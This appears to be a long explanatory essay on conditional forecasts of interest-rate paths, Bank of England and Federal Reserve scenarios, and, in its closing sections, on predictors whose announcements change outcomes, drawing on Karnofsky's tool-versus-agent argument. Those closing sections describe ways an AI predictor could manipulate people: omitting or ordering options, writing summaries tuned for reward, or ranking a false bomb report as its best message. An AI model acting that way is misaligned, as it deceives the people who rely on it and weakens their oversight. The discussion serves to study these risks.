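policy rate = 1.5 × inflation

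The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below its sustainable level. Interest rates and inflation are per quarter, and everything is measured as a difference from its normal level. The expression in brackets is the real interest rate. The last line is the policy rule, under which the bank raises its rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of inflation.

The bank's interest-rate rule leaves only one forecast, but it also determines the path of rates. To forecast what would happen on a different path, a forecaster has to assume that the bank departs from its rule and decide whether people expect the departure.

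### Adding surprises to the usual rule

In the older method, people in the model don't anticipate the alternative rate path. The forecaster starts with the bank's usual rule and, in the first quarter, adds whatever surprise brings the rate to the desired level. People react to the new rate but expect the bank to follow its usual rule from then on. The forecaster then adds a new surprise each quarter until the end of the path.

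People who are surprised in the same direction every quarter will eventually suspect that the bank has changed its behaviour, and their expectations will change as a result. This is the effect Lucas warned about. In *Modest Policy Interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2002) ask when a forecaster can safely ignore it. They call a departure from the rule *modest* if it is too small to significantly change people's beliefs about how the bank behaves.

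One test compares an alternative path's departure from the bank's usual policy with the bank's past behaviour. The forecaster calculates the combined effect that the policy surprises along the path would have on, say, output, and divides it by the standard deviation of the effects that ordinary policy surprises would have over the same period. The departure passes if the result is between −2 and 2.

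Leeper and Zha applied the test to a statistical model of the US economy, estimated from monthly data since 1959. In September 1990, the Federal Reserve's main rate was 8.20%. Holding it there for four years, the kind of constant path many central banks assumed, failed the test badly, with scores of −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment. The economy would have been weakening, so the Fed would have cut rates under its usual rule, and keeping them at 8.20% required larger and larger surprises.

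Departures lasting four months scored much better. In one, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by half a percentage point in October 1990 and by another quarter of a point by January. All the scores were between −1.5 and 1.5, yet the departure roughly doubled the estimated chance of a recession in 1991, to more than one half. A forecaster can therefore use the method for some decisions that policy makers care about.

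A small departure that lasts can be riskier than a large one that ends quickly. Leeper and Zha show this in a theoretical model where the central bank sometimes switches between slow and fast money growth, and people have to infer which policy is in force. They compare two departures of the same total size. One adds a surprise of two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years, and the other adds a surprise of eight standard deviations every month for four months.

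After the long departure, people are almost certain that the bank has switched policies. This belief lowers output by nearly 4%, which cancels the boost the surprises would otherwise have given. The short departure also convinces people of a switch, but they change their minds back when it ends, and after four years its effect on output through beliefs is almost gone.

The two policies in that example are deliberately far apart. When Leeper and Zha used policies closer to US experience, the long departure still failed the test but hardly changed people's beliefs. A failure therefore warns that the forecast may be wrong but doesn't prove it. The test can also miss a problem if people already suspect a policy change, because even a small departure may then change their beliefs a lot.

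### When people hear the path in advance and believe it

*Anticipated Alternative Instrument-Rate Paths in Policy Simulations* (Laséen and Svensson, 2009) presents a method for a central bank that announces its interest-rate path and is believed. The method still adds shocks to the bank's usual interest-rate rule, but it assumes people know about all of them from the start. Treating the shocks as surprises would be a poor description of a bank that publishes its path.

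Economic models of this kind keep track of the *state* of the economy, a list of everything already determined when the quarter begins, such as last quarter's output and interest rate. Laséen and Svensson add the expected policy shocks to this list. For a path covering this quarter and the next T quarters, the method works as follows:

1. Add T + 1 numbers to the state, one for the shock that people expect in each quarter of the path.
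2. Move these numbers up one place each quarter, so that next quarter's expected shock becomes the current one. After the path ends, the expected shocks are zero and the bank returns to its usual rule.
3. Solve the enlarged model with standard software. Every future variable, including the policy rate, is then a linear function of today's state.
4. Choose the T + 1 shocks that make the policy rate equal the desired rate in each of the T + 1 quarters.

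If X is the original state and z is the list of expected shocks, step 4 means solving

F × M^τ × (X, z) = desired rate τ quarters from now, for τ = 0, 1, ..., T.

The matrix M maps the current quarter's state to the next quarter's, and F maps a state to its policy rate. A four-quarter rate path gives four equations in four unknown shocks. Once the forecaster has solved for the shocks, the same matrices give inflation, output and everything else in the model. If the bank later changes its plans, the forecaster revises the list of expected shocks.

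The three-line model shows why it matters whether people know the path. Suppose the bank keeps its annual policy rate one percentage point above normal for four quarters, then returns to its rule. The effects, with inflation at an annual rate, are:

| Quarter | Inflation, if each quarter is a surprise | Inflation, if people believe the path | Output gap, if each quarter is a surprise | Output gap, if people believe the path |
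|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −1.15 | −0.25% | −1.26% |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.65 | −0.25% | −0.85% |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.25% | −0.53% |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.25% | −0.25% |

The two methods give the same results in the fourth quarter, because either way people expect rates to be back to normal in the fifth. In the third quarter, people who believe the path expect weak spending and low inflation in the fourth, so they spend less and charge less immediately. In the second quarter, they expect the weaker third quarter, so the effect is larger still, and it is largest in the first. The effect doesn't build up this way when people are surprised each quarter, because they always expect the high rate to end the next quarter. In the first quarter, the effect on inflation is more than eleven times as large when people believe the path as when they are surprised each quarter.

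Laséen and Svensson compared the methods in Ramses, the main forecasting model of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. They simulated raising the policy rate by 0.25 percentage points for four quarters. Inflation, output and the real interest rate all moved more when people knew the path beforehand. Knowing the path made no difference in an older US model in which expectations play no separate role.

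The gap was much wider on longer paths. When Laséen and Svensson held the rate 0.25 percentage points higher for nine quarters, they needed a chart running from −15% to 15% to show the effects if people believed the path, but only from −0.4% to 0.6% if the higher rates came as surprises.

Extending the believed path by one quarter, to ten, reversed its effect. A policy rate 0.25 points above normal now produced high inflation and a negative real rate. Inflation in Ramses is so sensitive to the real rate that a long period of high real rates would lower expected inflation by more than it raised the real rate. The policy rate is the sum of the two, so it would fall. In the model, the policy rate can stay high for ten quarters only if expected inflation rises and the real rate falls. In a smaller US model, the reversal came after six quarters.

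A forecast is of little use for choosing policy if adding three months to the interest-rate path changes it from deep deflation to high inflation. Laséen and Svensson advise forecasters to keep paths short enough to avoid this. Other models give equally strange results. *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models* (Harrison, 2014) cites a calculation in which a promise to keep rates four percentage points lower for two years, if believed, immediately raises annual inflation by around 50 percentage points.

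The right method depends partly on whether people believe the bank will follow its rate path, which can't be determined from the path alone. Laséen and Svensson consider it more relevant to assume that people believe the path when the bank publishes one, but they note that the Riksbank's path had sometimes been far from credible. In those periods, it might have been more accurate to treat the bank's rate decisions as surprises.

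### One rate path, three inflation forecasts

Both methods assume that people expect the bank to return to its usual rule eventually. Galí (2010) examines what happens if the bank keeps to the same path for a different reason. He compares the surprise method with two others, in which people know the rule the bank is following and the bank never surprises them.

In one, the bank reacts to growth in total spending:

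rate = path + γ × (inflation + change in output gap − last quarter's path rate).

In the other, it reacts to unexpected inflation:

rate = path + γ × (inflation + last quarter's real rate − last quarter's path rate).

If the bank kept to its path last quarter, the bracketed term in the second formula equals inflation minus the inflation people had expected. In both formulas, γ is a number above 1 that sets how strongly the bank reacts.

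In the model, the bank never leaves the path, although these rules allow it to. Under either rule, if the rate is off the path today, people must expect it to be γ times as far off next quarter. With γ = 2, they would have to expect a gap of 0.1 percentage points to grow to 0.2, then 0.4, and so on without limit. Economists who use these models normally exclude such expectations, so the gap must be zero.

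Galí tests the three methods with a cost shock, such as a jump in energy prices, that fades by half each quarter. Under its usual rule, the bank would respond by raising its annual rate by 1.5 points. He asks what would happen if it left the rate unchanged. His equations give the following figures, where inflation and the real rate are differences from normal, in percentage points at an annual rate:

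| How the bank sets its rate | Inflation, 1st quarter | Inflation, 2nd quarter | Output gap, 1st quarter | Real rate, 1st quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, through surprises | 1.15 | 0.58 | −0.13% | −0.50 |
| Unchanged, reacting to spending growth | 0.81 | 0.19 | −0.20% | −0.19 |
| Unchanged, reacting to unexpected inflation | 0.00 | −0.41 | −0.76% | 0.41 |
| Usual rule, with the rate raised | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50% | 1.00 |

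The policy rate is the same in the top three rows, but first-quarter inflation ranges from zero to 1.15 points. By the second quarter, inflation is above normal in some forecasts and below normal in others.

The real rates in the last column explain much of the difference. With an unchanged policy rate, borrowing is cheap if people expect inflation and expensive if they expect prices to fall. Output also depends on the real rates people expect in later quarters, so it can fall even when the current real rate does. These expectations depend on how people think the bank would react if inflation or spending departed from the forecast. If they know that the bank would respond to any unexpected inflation, the cost shock can't cause any unexpected inflation, and output has to fall far enough to offset the shock.

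As long as γ is above 1, a bank that would react weakly gets the same forecast as one that would react strongly, if both react to the same thing. An observer who saw only the interest rates couldn't tell any of these banks apart.

No real bank is likely to follow either of Galí's alternative rules exactly, and the three-line model is very simple. But he found similar disagreements in Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's much more detailed model of the US economy. Many central banks use models descended from it. The forecasts often differed by a percentage point or more. The main exception was a shock to firms' profit margins, for which two of the three methods gave similar results.

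Galí concludes that the meaning of a forecast conditional only on a rate path is doubtful, because the path gives no reason to choose one of these methods over the others. The condition "if the rate stays at 4%" is like "if most of these drivers divert" on the smoothed bridge. Each covers several situations with different outcomes, so no single number is correct for it.

### Publishing the rule

To solve this problem, Galí proposes making the forecast conditional on a policy rule. A rule specifies what the bank would do in every situation in the model, including those that never arise, so a suitable rule leaves only one forecast. In the toy example, the bank could publish a promise to raise rates whenever inflation looked likely to exceed 2%. If people believed the promise, they would have little reason to expect 4% inflation.

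This works only if the public knows the bank's rule. Galí stresses in the 2008 paper that the model has a single outcome because the public believes the bank will respond to inflation. If the bank kept its rule secret, its own calculations would be precise, but nobody else would know which outcome to expect.

A bank can combine a chosen interest-rate path with a rule, for instance by assuming unchanged rates for four quarters and its usual rule afterwards. Laséen and Svensson's method produces one forecast for each such combination. They agree with Galí that the forecast depends on which rule follows the path and when the bank switches to it, so the condition has to include both.

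Once a bank makes its forecasts conditional on a rule, Galí sees little reason to use any rule except the one it follows. Using that rule also gives the bank its best forecast of what will happen. That seems right for a bank that wants to publish one forecast, but a committee that hasn't decided what to do would need a forecast for each rule under consideration to compare policies. Most committees also don't set rates by a formula, so any rule they published would only approximate their behaviour.

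### Keeping departures small and short

Forecasters can instead keep using rate paths, but only for departures from the usual rule that pass Leeper and Zha's test. These departures give people no reason to doubt the rule, so forecasters can assume that people still believe in it.

A small departure from the usual rule is safe only if people believed in that rule to begin with. Making the departure smaller would not by itself make Galí's three forecasts converge. In his example, if the bank reacts to unexpected inflation, first-quarter inflation is zero on any interest-rate path, even the one the usual rule would have produced, whereas the usual rule itself gives inflation of 1.00.

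Harrison extended the test to paths that people hear about in advance. He used a version of the Smets–Wouters model, estimated on US data from 1984 to 2008, to study a promise to hold the Federal Reserve's rate at 0.125% for all of 2009. In the usual calculation, where people expect shocks to the rule only during those four quarters, the model's growth and inflation jumped and the promise failed the test.

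Harrison then allowed people to expect shocks over twelve quarters. Rates in 2009 were the same as before, but later rates were higher than they would have been without the promise. The effects on growth and inflation were considerably smaller, although the promise still narrowly failed. The two forecasts differed widely, despite having the same interest rates in 2009, because people expected different rates after that year.

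When Harrison required the promised interest-rate path to pass the test, the effects were much smaller than in the usual calculation. In many of his experiments, the path that passed was very close to the one he had wanted to study, so the requirement need not change the question much. But the results depend on which variables the forecaster tests and how far ahead, and Harrison's threshold was fairly loose.

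The restriction is the biggest problem when a central bank is considering something it has never done. In a financial crisis, policy makers may want to know what an exceptionally long period of low rates would achieve. The test can show that the model's forecast is unreliable, but it can't produce a better one. A better forecast would require a model of how people revise their beliefs about the bank, and Harrison says such a model is usually too complex to build at the scale central banks require.

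## What central banks publish, and the Bank of England's scenarios of 2026

Central banks use the word "scenario" for two exercises. In a *shock scenario*, something outside the bank's control changes, such as the price of oil. In a *rate-path scenario*, outside conditions stay the same and the bank sets different interest rates. Only a rate-path scenario shows how the outcome depends on the bank's announcements and decisions.

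A briefing that Federal Reserve staff wrote for their policy makers in November 1999 put both in one table. Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026), in *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*, reproduce its forecasts of US economic growth, in per cent:

| Assumption | Growth in 2000 | Growth in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Faster productivity growth | 4.2 | 5.6 |
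| Slower productivity growth | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Share prices fall by 20% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Fed keeps its rate flat | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Fed tightens policy | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The bottom two rows are rate-path scenarios. Growth is higher with a flat rate than in the baseline, so the baseline evidently assumed that rates would rise. Choosing a flat rate over tighter policy changes growth by only 0.4 percentage points in 2000, but by 1.4 points in 2001. The shock scenarios in the rows above show policy makers how events could change the outcome, for better or worse, but not what a different decision would achieve.

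The Fed releases these briefings only years later, so investors couldn't react to this one at the time. The staff privately showed the committee the outcomes under a few possible forecasts and left the choice to the committee.

### What a shock scenario assumes about interest rates

If oil prices jump, the central bank will probably change its interest rate, so a shock scenario needs an assumption about policy too. The forecaster can let the bank respond, usually through a policy rule, or keep the rate on the path in the main forecast.

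Bell, Chavaz, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty*, use a small economic model to simulate a surge in demand that would raise inflation by two percentage points over two years if the bank kept to its original path for interest rates. When the bank responds, higher rates halve that increase.

A shock scenario can mislead readers whether or not it assumes that the bank responds. If the bank responds, inflation stays near the target, and people may wonder why rates need to rise. If it doesn't, the bank may appear willing to tolerate high inflation. Bell and colleagues suggest publishing both versions. Together they would also form a rate-path scenario, because they have the same shock and differ only in the bank's response.

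Many banks publish only the version with unchanged rates. A bank may not know how it would act in a hypothetical situation, and a rule estimated from its past behaviour may be a poor guide.

### Who publishes what

Bell and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, examined 25 central banks' reports and policy statements from 2006, 2012, 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the banks published scenarios before the pandemic, and about 45% did in 2025. Nearly three-quarters still published fan charts, which draw widening bands around a forecast to show how far off it might be. A fan chart can't show that the economy may take one of two distinct paths, such as one with a vaccine and one without, which is partly why more central banks now publish scenarios.

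More than 55% of central banks gave verbal guidance about their future rates in the 2010s, but only 20% did in 2025. The public had often taken conditional guidance as a promise, which hurt banks that had to raise rates quickly after the pandemic. The share of banks that publish their own rate path has risen steadily since 2006, and so has the share that include a rate path with their scenarios, but neither had passed a third by 2025.

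Witmer and Jain (2026), in *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy*, a staff paper from the Bank of Canada, compare nine central banks:

| What the bank publishes about future rates | Central banks |
|---|---|
| Its own path | New Zealand (since 1997), Norway (2005), Sweden (2007) |
| Each policy maker's projection, without names | United States (2012) |
| Forecasts based on a market path | Australia, the euro area, the United Kingdom |
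| No path | Canada, Japan |

Constant paths, once the usual choice, have disappeared from the main forecasts of all nine.

A central bank that publishes its own rate path forecasts the outcome on one path, the one it expects to follow. Scenarios with other rate paths show how the outcome would differ. Norway's central bank, for example, has shown what would happen, given new information, if it kept to the rate path from its previous report. Readers can compare that with the new forecast to see what the change of path should achieve. Sweden's Riksbank regularly published alternative rate paths in its older reports, but its later scenarios have often used the main path.

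The Riksbank's report of April 2022 included a scenario with higher inflation and showed how its rate might respond. By June, inflation was close to that scenario, but the bank's new rate path differed from the one it had shown. This supports Bell and colleagues' doubts about whether banks can predict their own behaviour. Witmer and Jain report little market reaction, perhaps because the April report had warned that the actual response could differ.

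### Arguments about publishing a path

Witmer and Jain see several benefits in publishing a rate path. Without one, readers of a Canadian inflation forecast can't tell how much of the expected fall in inflation depends on high interest rates. A path would also help people hold the bank to account. If it helped them anticipate decisions, it could also reduce market swings around announcements.

One objection is that the bank might have no agreed interest rate path to publish. Canada's Governing Council decides by consensus and agrees only on the current rate. Witmer and Jain suggest that its members may be able to agree on an inflation forecast because they don't have to agree on the rate path behind it. One member might expect 2% inflation with rates at 3%, and another might expect the same inflation with rates at 4%. The published forecast would then depend on a different rate path for each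 of them.

Another objection is that rate forecasts are poor. Between 2000 and 2019, the Canadian staff's projections did little to predict rate changes more than one or two quarters ahead. This is a good reason not to present a path as a prediction, but a weaker argument against rate-path scenarios, because a forecast of what a path would lead to can be correct even if the bank is unlikely to follow it.

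Witmer and Jain also worry that the public would treat a path as a promise, or pay more attention to interest rates than to the inflation target. They favour publishing more of the material that staff give to policy makers. One of their options is to publish forecasts based on the highest and lowest paths that markets had expected since the last report, which would provide a small part of an outcome map.

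### The Bernanke review

After the large forecasting errors that followed the pandemic, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. As Witmer and Jain explain, his 2024 report criticised the Bank for relying on the path of interest rates that markets expect, because its committee may expect to set different rates.

Bernanke recommended that the Bank publish scenarios to compare the effects of alternative policy paths, show the damage from outside risks such as an energy shock, test how policy would perform if the Bank's assumptions about the economy were wrong, and help explain past errors. Comparing policy paths requires scenarios with different interest-rate paths, so an energy-price scenario with a single rate path doesn't do this.

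### The reports of 2026

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February still had a central projection, which most of the Monetary Policy Committee accepted as a reasonable baseline. The projection used a market path that peaked at 3.7%. Then a conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and in April the Bank published three scenarios without calling any of them central.

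The scenarios differ mainly in energy prices and in *second-round effects*, which occur when workers and firms respond to expensive energy by raising wages and other prices. In Scenario A, energy prices follow the futures market, where traders agree prices for later delivery, and there are no second-round effects. In Scenario B, energy stays expensive for longer and the second-round effects are modest. In Scenario C, oil peaks at $130 a barrel instead of $108, gas prices peak at nearly twice their peak in the other scenarios, and the second-round effects are strong.

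In July, the Bank of England brought back a central projection and added a milder and an adverse scenario. The forecasts for annual inflation, in per cent, were:

| Report | Projection | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Scenario A | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| April | Scenario B | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| April | Scenario C | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| July | Central | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| July | Milder | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
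| July | Adverse | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

(The April figures are for the second quarter of each year and the July figures for the third.)

The projections in the table are all shock scenarios, and within each report they use the same market path for interest rates. The April path peaks at 4.2% in 2027, and the July path is also at 4.2% that year. Using one path makes the effects of the shocks easy to compare, because interest rates don't differ between scenarios. But the Bank would hardly set the same rates with inflation at 5.6% as at 2.9%, so the projections can't all be forecasts of what it would let happen.

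A separate section of each report also simulated other rate paths, using simple rules for how the Bank might respond. In April, the rules suggested that returning inflation to the target in Scenario C would require rates well above the market path, which would weaken the economy. In July, the rules gave rates above the market path in the adverse scenario. In the central and milder projections, they gave rates similar to the market path for a year and lower after that.

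The simulations come closer to what Bernanke wanted, because they keep the shock the same and change the policy. But they assume that everyone knows which scenario will unfold, and the committee has to set rates without knowing. The July report also warns against reading the simulated paths as alternative paths for the Bank's own rate. The market path includes a *risk premium*, the extra return that investors want for bearing uncertainty. Households and firms pay this premium too, so the simulations describe how tight borrowing conditions are overall. If the premium fell, conditions could ease without a rate cut by the Bank. The simulated paths therefore don't show what would happen if the Bank announced a rate of, say, 3.5%.

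In November, the Bank of England raised its rate from 3.75% to 4%. Energy prices had climbed again, and the Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. That is closer to Scenario C's 5.6% than to Scenario B's 3.2%, although in July the Bank had considered outcomes as bad as Scenario C less likely than its adverse scenario. But Scenario C also assumed strong second-round effects, and the Bank still saw little sign of them. The small rise therefore doesn't show whether the April simulations for Scenario C were a good guide to what the Bank would do.

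### The puzzle for readers of a market-path forecast

Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, argued in his June speech *Central reservations* that forecasts based on market rates had left readers with "a convoluted fixed-point problem". They had to work out what the Bank intended from a forecast that assumed something else.

Suppose inflation in two years will be 2% if the policy rate averages 3%, and half a percentage point lower for each percentage point the rate is above 3%. Markets expect a rate of 4%, so the Bank publishes an inflation forecast of 1.5%. This is below its 2% target, so readers infer that the Bank will set lower rates than markets expect, but the forecast doesn't show how much lower.

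Traders who think that raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by a full point will now expect a rate of 3.5%. The Bank's next forecast uses this new market path and shows inflation of 1.75%, so they revise their expectation again, to 3.25%. The Bank could have told them at the start that the forecast equals the target at 3%, the only rate at which they have no reason to revise again.

The committee knew that people read its forecasts this way. According to Taylor, when the market path took inflation too far from the target, the committee sometimes used its judgement to make sizeable adjustments to the forecast and send the right signal about rates. This undermines the conditional forecast, because readers need to know what inflation would follow from the market path, and an adjusted figure also contains a hint about where the Bank thinks rates should go.

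Taylor also objects that the market path has predicted UK and US rates very poorly for at least 20 years. Recently it has been well above 3%, which is both his and the Bank staff's central estimate of the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. He attributes much of the gap to risk premiums. They belong in the forecast because they affect what borrowers pay, but they make the path a distorted guide to the Bank's future rate.

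With such high rates in the forecast, inflation should have been below the target. When Taylor's colleagues ran the published forecasts through the Bank's main model, they found that the forecasts implicitly assumed future boosts to demand that would keep inflation near 2%. The boosts didn't arrive, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the Bank repeatedly had to revise its inflation forecasts down and its estimates of spare capacity up.

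He notes that the old constant-rate forecasts could, in principle, have avoided the fixed-point problem. Presumably this is because a constant path doesn't change when traders change their expectations, so readers don't have to work through a feedback loop.

### Why Taylor still wants a central forecast

Taylor nevertheless defends the central forecast. He argues that every scenario departs from some central case, so the Bank needs one even if it doesn't publish it. An error in the central case will also spread to the scenarios staff build from it. And if the Bank offers no view of the most likely outcome, markets and commentators will supply their own.

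He illustrated this by adding the forecast the Bank would normally have published in April, which he called Scenario T. It combined market energy prices with the usual assumption about second-round effects. This put it near Scenarios A and B, while Scenario C was far out in the tail. At the time, the staff judged C's energy prices to be at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by the options market.

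Scenario T also exposed a weakness in the April set. Energy prices and second-round effects both get worse from A to B to C, so a reader can't tell how much of the extra inflation comes from each. Taylor showed all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. Energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year, and second-round effects mattered more in the second and third. A quiet first year would therefore be weak evidence that second-round effects weren't coming. However, the grid has no dimension for interest rates, so it doesn't show what the Bank could do about either influence.

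Taylor wants the Bank to consider publishing its own path for interest rates, as the Riksbank does. He dismisses the objection that committee members would never agree, because members of the Fed and the Riksbank presumably disagree too. Taylor describes the Riksbank's path as one that staff produce from models, whereas Witmer and Jain describe it as one that the board tries to make acceptable to most of its members. A staff path would be easier to agree to publish, but readers would learn less from it about what the committee intends.

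If the Bank published its own rate path, readers wouldn't have to work out its intentions. In the example above, the Bank would publish a rate of 3% and inflation of 2%. Readers would still have only one entry and couldn't see what a rate of 2% or 4% would do. To show that, the Bank would also have to publish scenarios with different rate paths.

### What past errors can show

Taylor warns against judging a conditional forecast by its outcome alone. In August 2021, the Bank badly underestimated the inflation that peaked in late 2022. Its staff later reran the models they had used at the time with the actual energy prices and other outside conditions, which accounted for much of the error. Taylor thinks it is unfair to blame the forecasters for surprises in the rest of the world.

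The comparison is a fair way to judge the models, but the whole error affected the public. Someone who needed to budget for 2022 gained little from a forecast that would have been right if energy had stayed cheap. Rerunning the models also doesn't test what would have happened if the Bank had raised rates earlier.

### Half a century of scenarios at the Federal Reserve

Herbst and colleagues collected 1,265 scenarios that Fed staff presented to policy makers between 1968 and 2020. The earliest were two possible futures for the international monetary system, written after a crisis in the gold market. By the early 2000s, a typical briefing had six or seven scenarios, most of them produced with a large model of the US economy. The researchers sorted the scenarios into six groups, including demand, supply and financial markets. They used a language model for the initial classification, then checked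 it themselves.

The study covers shock scenarios. It leaves out scenarios that differed from the baseline only in the Fed's interest rate or its bond holdings, such as the flat-rate and tighter-policy rows from 1999. If the staff had run a shock with and without a response from the Fed, the study includes only the version with a response.

Herbst and colleagues checked which projection from each meeting came closest to actual growth and core inflation (inflation without food and energy) a year later. They weighted the two errors equally and focused on the years from 2000 to the start of the pandemic. The baseline came closest only 16% of the time, barely more than the 14% expected from picking one projection at random.

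The baseline may still have been better than a random scenario. Suppose it forecasts growth of 2% and six alternatives forecast 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2.5%, 3% and 3.5%. The baseline comes closest only if growth is between 1.75% and 2.25%, but it could still have a smaller average error than any alternative picked beforehand. Herbst and colleagues treat the 14% as only a rough benchmark and conclude that the alternatives were plausible, which the result supports.

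Some of the closest scenarios also assumed the right kind of shock. One from February 2000 assumed a fall in share prices, and one from June 2006, "Housing Slump", came near the peak of the housing market. The scenarios were much less accurate about the size of the effects. In the financial crisis and the pandemic, even the closest one could miss by more than 2.5 on the study's combined measure of error in growth and inflation.

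A scenario can also be the closest match to the outcome even if the events it describes don't happen. The best match from 2018 was a March scenario called "Recession", but the US economy had no recession in the following year. A September 2018 scenario with the same name has the same growth as the baseline until the end of 2020 and a downturn only from 2021, so a comparison after one year couldn't test the downturn.

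Rate-path scenarios would be even harder to score. The Fed could follow only one of the paths its staff described in November 1999, so no later growth figure could confirm the 1.4-point gap between the two rate-path rows.

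## Using the map to choose the announcement

Someone who has an outcome map and knows which outcomes they prefer can use the map to plan: they score every entry and make the announcement with the best score. (A performatively optimal model comes from the same procedure, with the model's own prediction error as the thing to minimise.)

Suppose the newspaper's editor wants the bank to survive. Any announcement below 0.5 keeps the chance of failure at 0.05, so she can announce the true chance, 0.05, without making failure more likely.

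The official at the bridge wants to prevent jams. Announcing a chance of 0.5 or more keeps the actual chance of a jam at 0.2, so all of her best announcements are false. The least false is 0.5. Even if she stopped trying to prevent jams, she couldn't make a true announcement, because no number she could announce matches the chance of a jam that would result.

The choice of announcement depends on whose preferences guide it. A speculator who profits if the bank fails would choose 0.9 from the editor's table, and that announcement would also be true.

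### When a true announcement costs something

The planner loses nothing by being honest at the bank, because the map is flat around 0.05 and announcing a slightly lower number wouldn't make the bank any safer. On the smooth bank-run map from the first section, though, announcing the true 0.1 leads to 0.1, while announcing 0.01 leads to 0.081. Wherever a map slopes at a fixed point, moving the announcement a little in one direction improves the outcome, so a planner who cares only about outcomes will prefer to announce a slightly false number.

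On the smoothed bridge, the lie is larger. Announcing 0.5 is true and leads to a 0.5 chance of a jam. Announcing 0.6 leads to 0.2, which makes the forecast wrong by 0.4. An official who also cares about accuracy could choose the announcement a that minimises

f(a) + w × |a − f(a)|,

where w is the weight she puts on error. The true announcement costs 0.5 and the useful one costs 0.2 + 0.4w, so she should tell the truth only if w is above 0.75. Nothing in the map tells her what w should be.

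### What the predictor still controls

A predictor that reports a map no longer chooses among fixed points. This removes one opportunity for manipulation, since a predictor rewarded for accuracy may prefer whichever fixed point is easiest to predict. But the predictor can still influence the reader's choice if it also decides which options to list.

It can leave entries out. The correct forecasts for the founder's startup are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so a list that stopped at 0.7 would include only the bleak one. It can also choose the spacing between entries. A table for the smoothed bridge that listed only multiples of 0.2 would omit the only correct forecast, 0.5.

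The order of the list matters if readers stop early, even when every entry is correct. Suppose the official accepts the first whole percentage that brings the chance of a jam below 0.3. On the smoothed bridge, she announces 0.57 if the list is in ascending order, which is too high by 0.28, and 1 if it is in descending order, which is too high by 0.8.

The predictor may also choose which consequences to mention. A table of jam probabilities, for example, leaves out the diverted cars that now pass a school. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that argues against relying on AI systems that only give advice, cites Armstrong's warning that a summary may omit a suggestion's main drawback or make the suggestion look as attractive as possible.

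When the forecast is a single probability, fixed rules remove most of this freedom. The service can require an entry for every whole percentage, in ascending order, each covering the same set of consequences. No such rule works for free-text answers, because someone has to propose the candidates first.

Whoever holds a private map also gains power over everyone who hears only the announcement. Drivers who hear 0.5 can't tell that the service expects 0.2. The service's plan depends on their not knowing, because they would react differently if they knew.

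### Tools that display options and leave the choice to people

The best-known argument in AI safety for separating prediction from choice is in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had overlooked a safer kind of system.

Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring options, and lets the user decide what to do. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program isn't trying to maximise anything by getting people to take its route,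 so he sees no reason to expect it to trick them.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person who sees both plans can reject the first.

Karnofsky's strongest argument is that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and correct their mistakes, whereas a tool lets people inspect its predictions and try them out first. The official at the bridge could announce 0.5 for a few weeks and see whether jams became rarer. If the map was wrong, she would cause some bad traffic but find out about the error.

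Karnofsky also answers the objection that a system needs to act to collect data. He says a tool can work from the data it has, recommend what else to collect, and explain why. This matters for outcome maps because learning one requires experiments on the public. Under his design, the predictor would suggest a trial announcement and people would decide whether to make it.

One reply is that ranking options is already planning. The tool and the agent do the same calculation, so a harmful plan that the agent would carry out appears at the top of the tool's list. Suppose the traffic service's predictor ranks every possible message by how well it prevents jams. A false report of a bomb on the bridge would probably rank above any forecast. The official would reject that message, but she might approve another that works through a harmful side effect she doesn't notice.

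This reply is especially strong for outcome maps, because the actions the tool ranks are messages. If the tool's display is public, showing the best message also sends it. Google Maps has this problem too. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that the many drivers who follow the routes the app displays change the traffic. This can even produce Braess's paradox, in which an extra route makes everyone slower because each driver takes whichever road is fastest for them.

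Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive also depends on how its developers build it. If they reward it for how users respond to its summaries, it may learn to write summaries that produce the rewarded response. He assumed that programmers could separate the calculation from the display, as they can in a route planner. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) describes modern AI systems as consisting mostly of an enormous set of numbers that nobody can interpret, and as learning to reach goals without anyone specifying how. Such a system may have no clear boundary between calculation and display. A design like the Predictor and Scaffold described earlier can restore some of that separation.

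### Whether people will keep making the choice

The other main reply is that users will automate the last step. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people want results more than advice, and that a person who must approve each action slows the system down. If a human accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed, a limit that a competitor can avoid by removing the human.

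The essay's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, human players improved the play by choosing among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, the essay says, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, were deciding more of the games. It also says that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow automation, but that the pressure to automate will probably continue.

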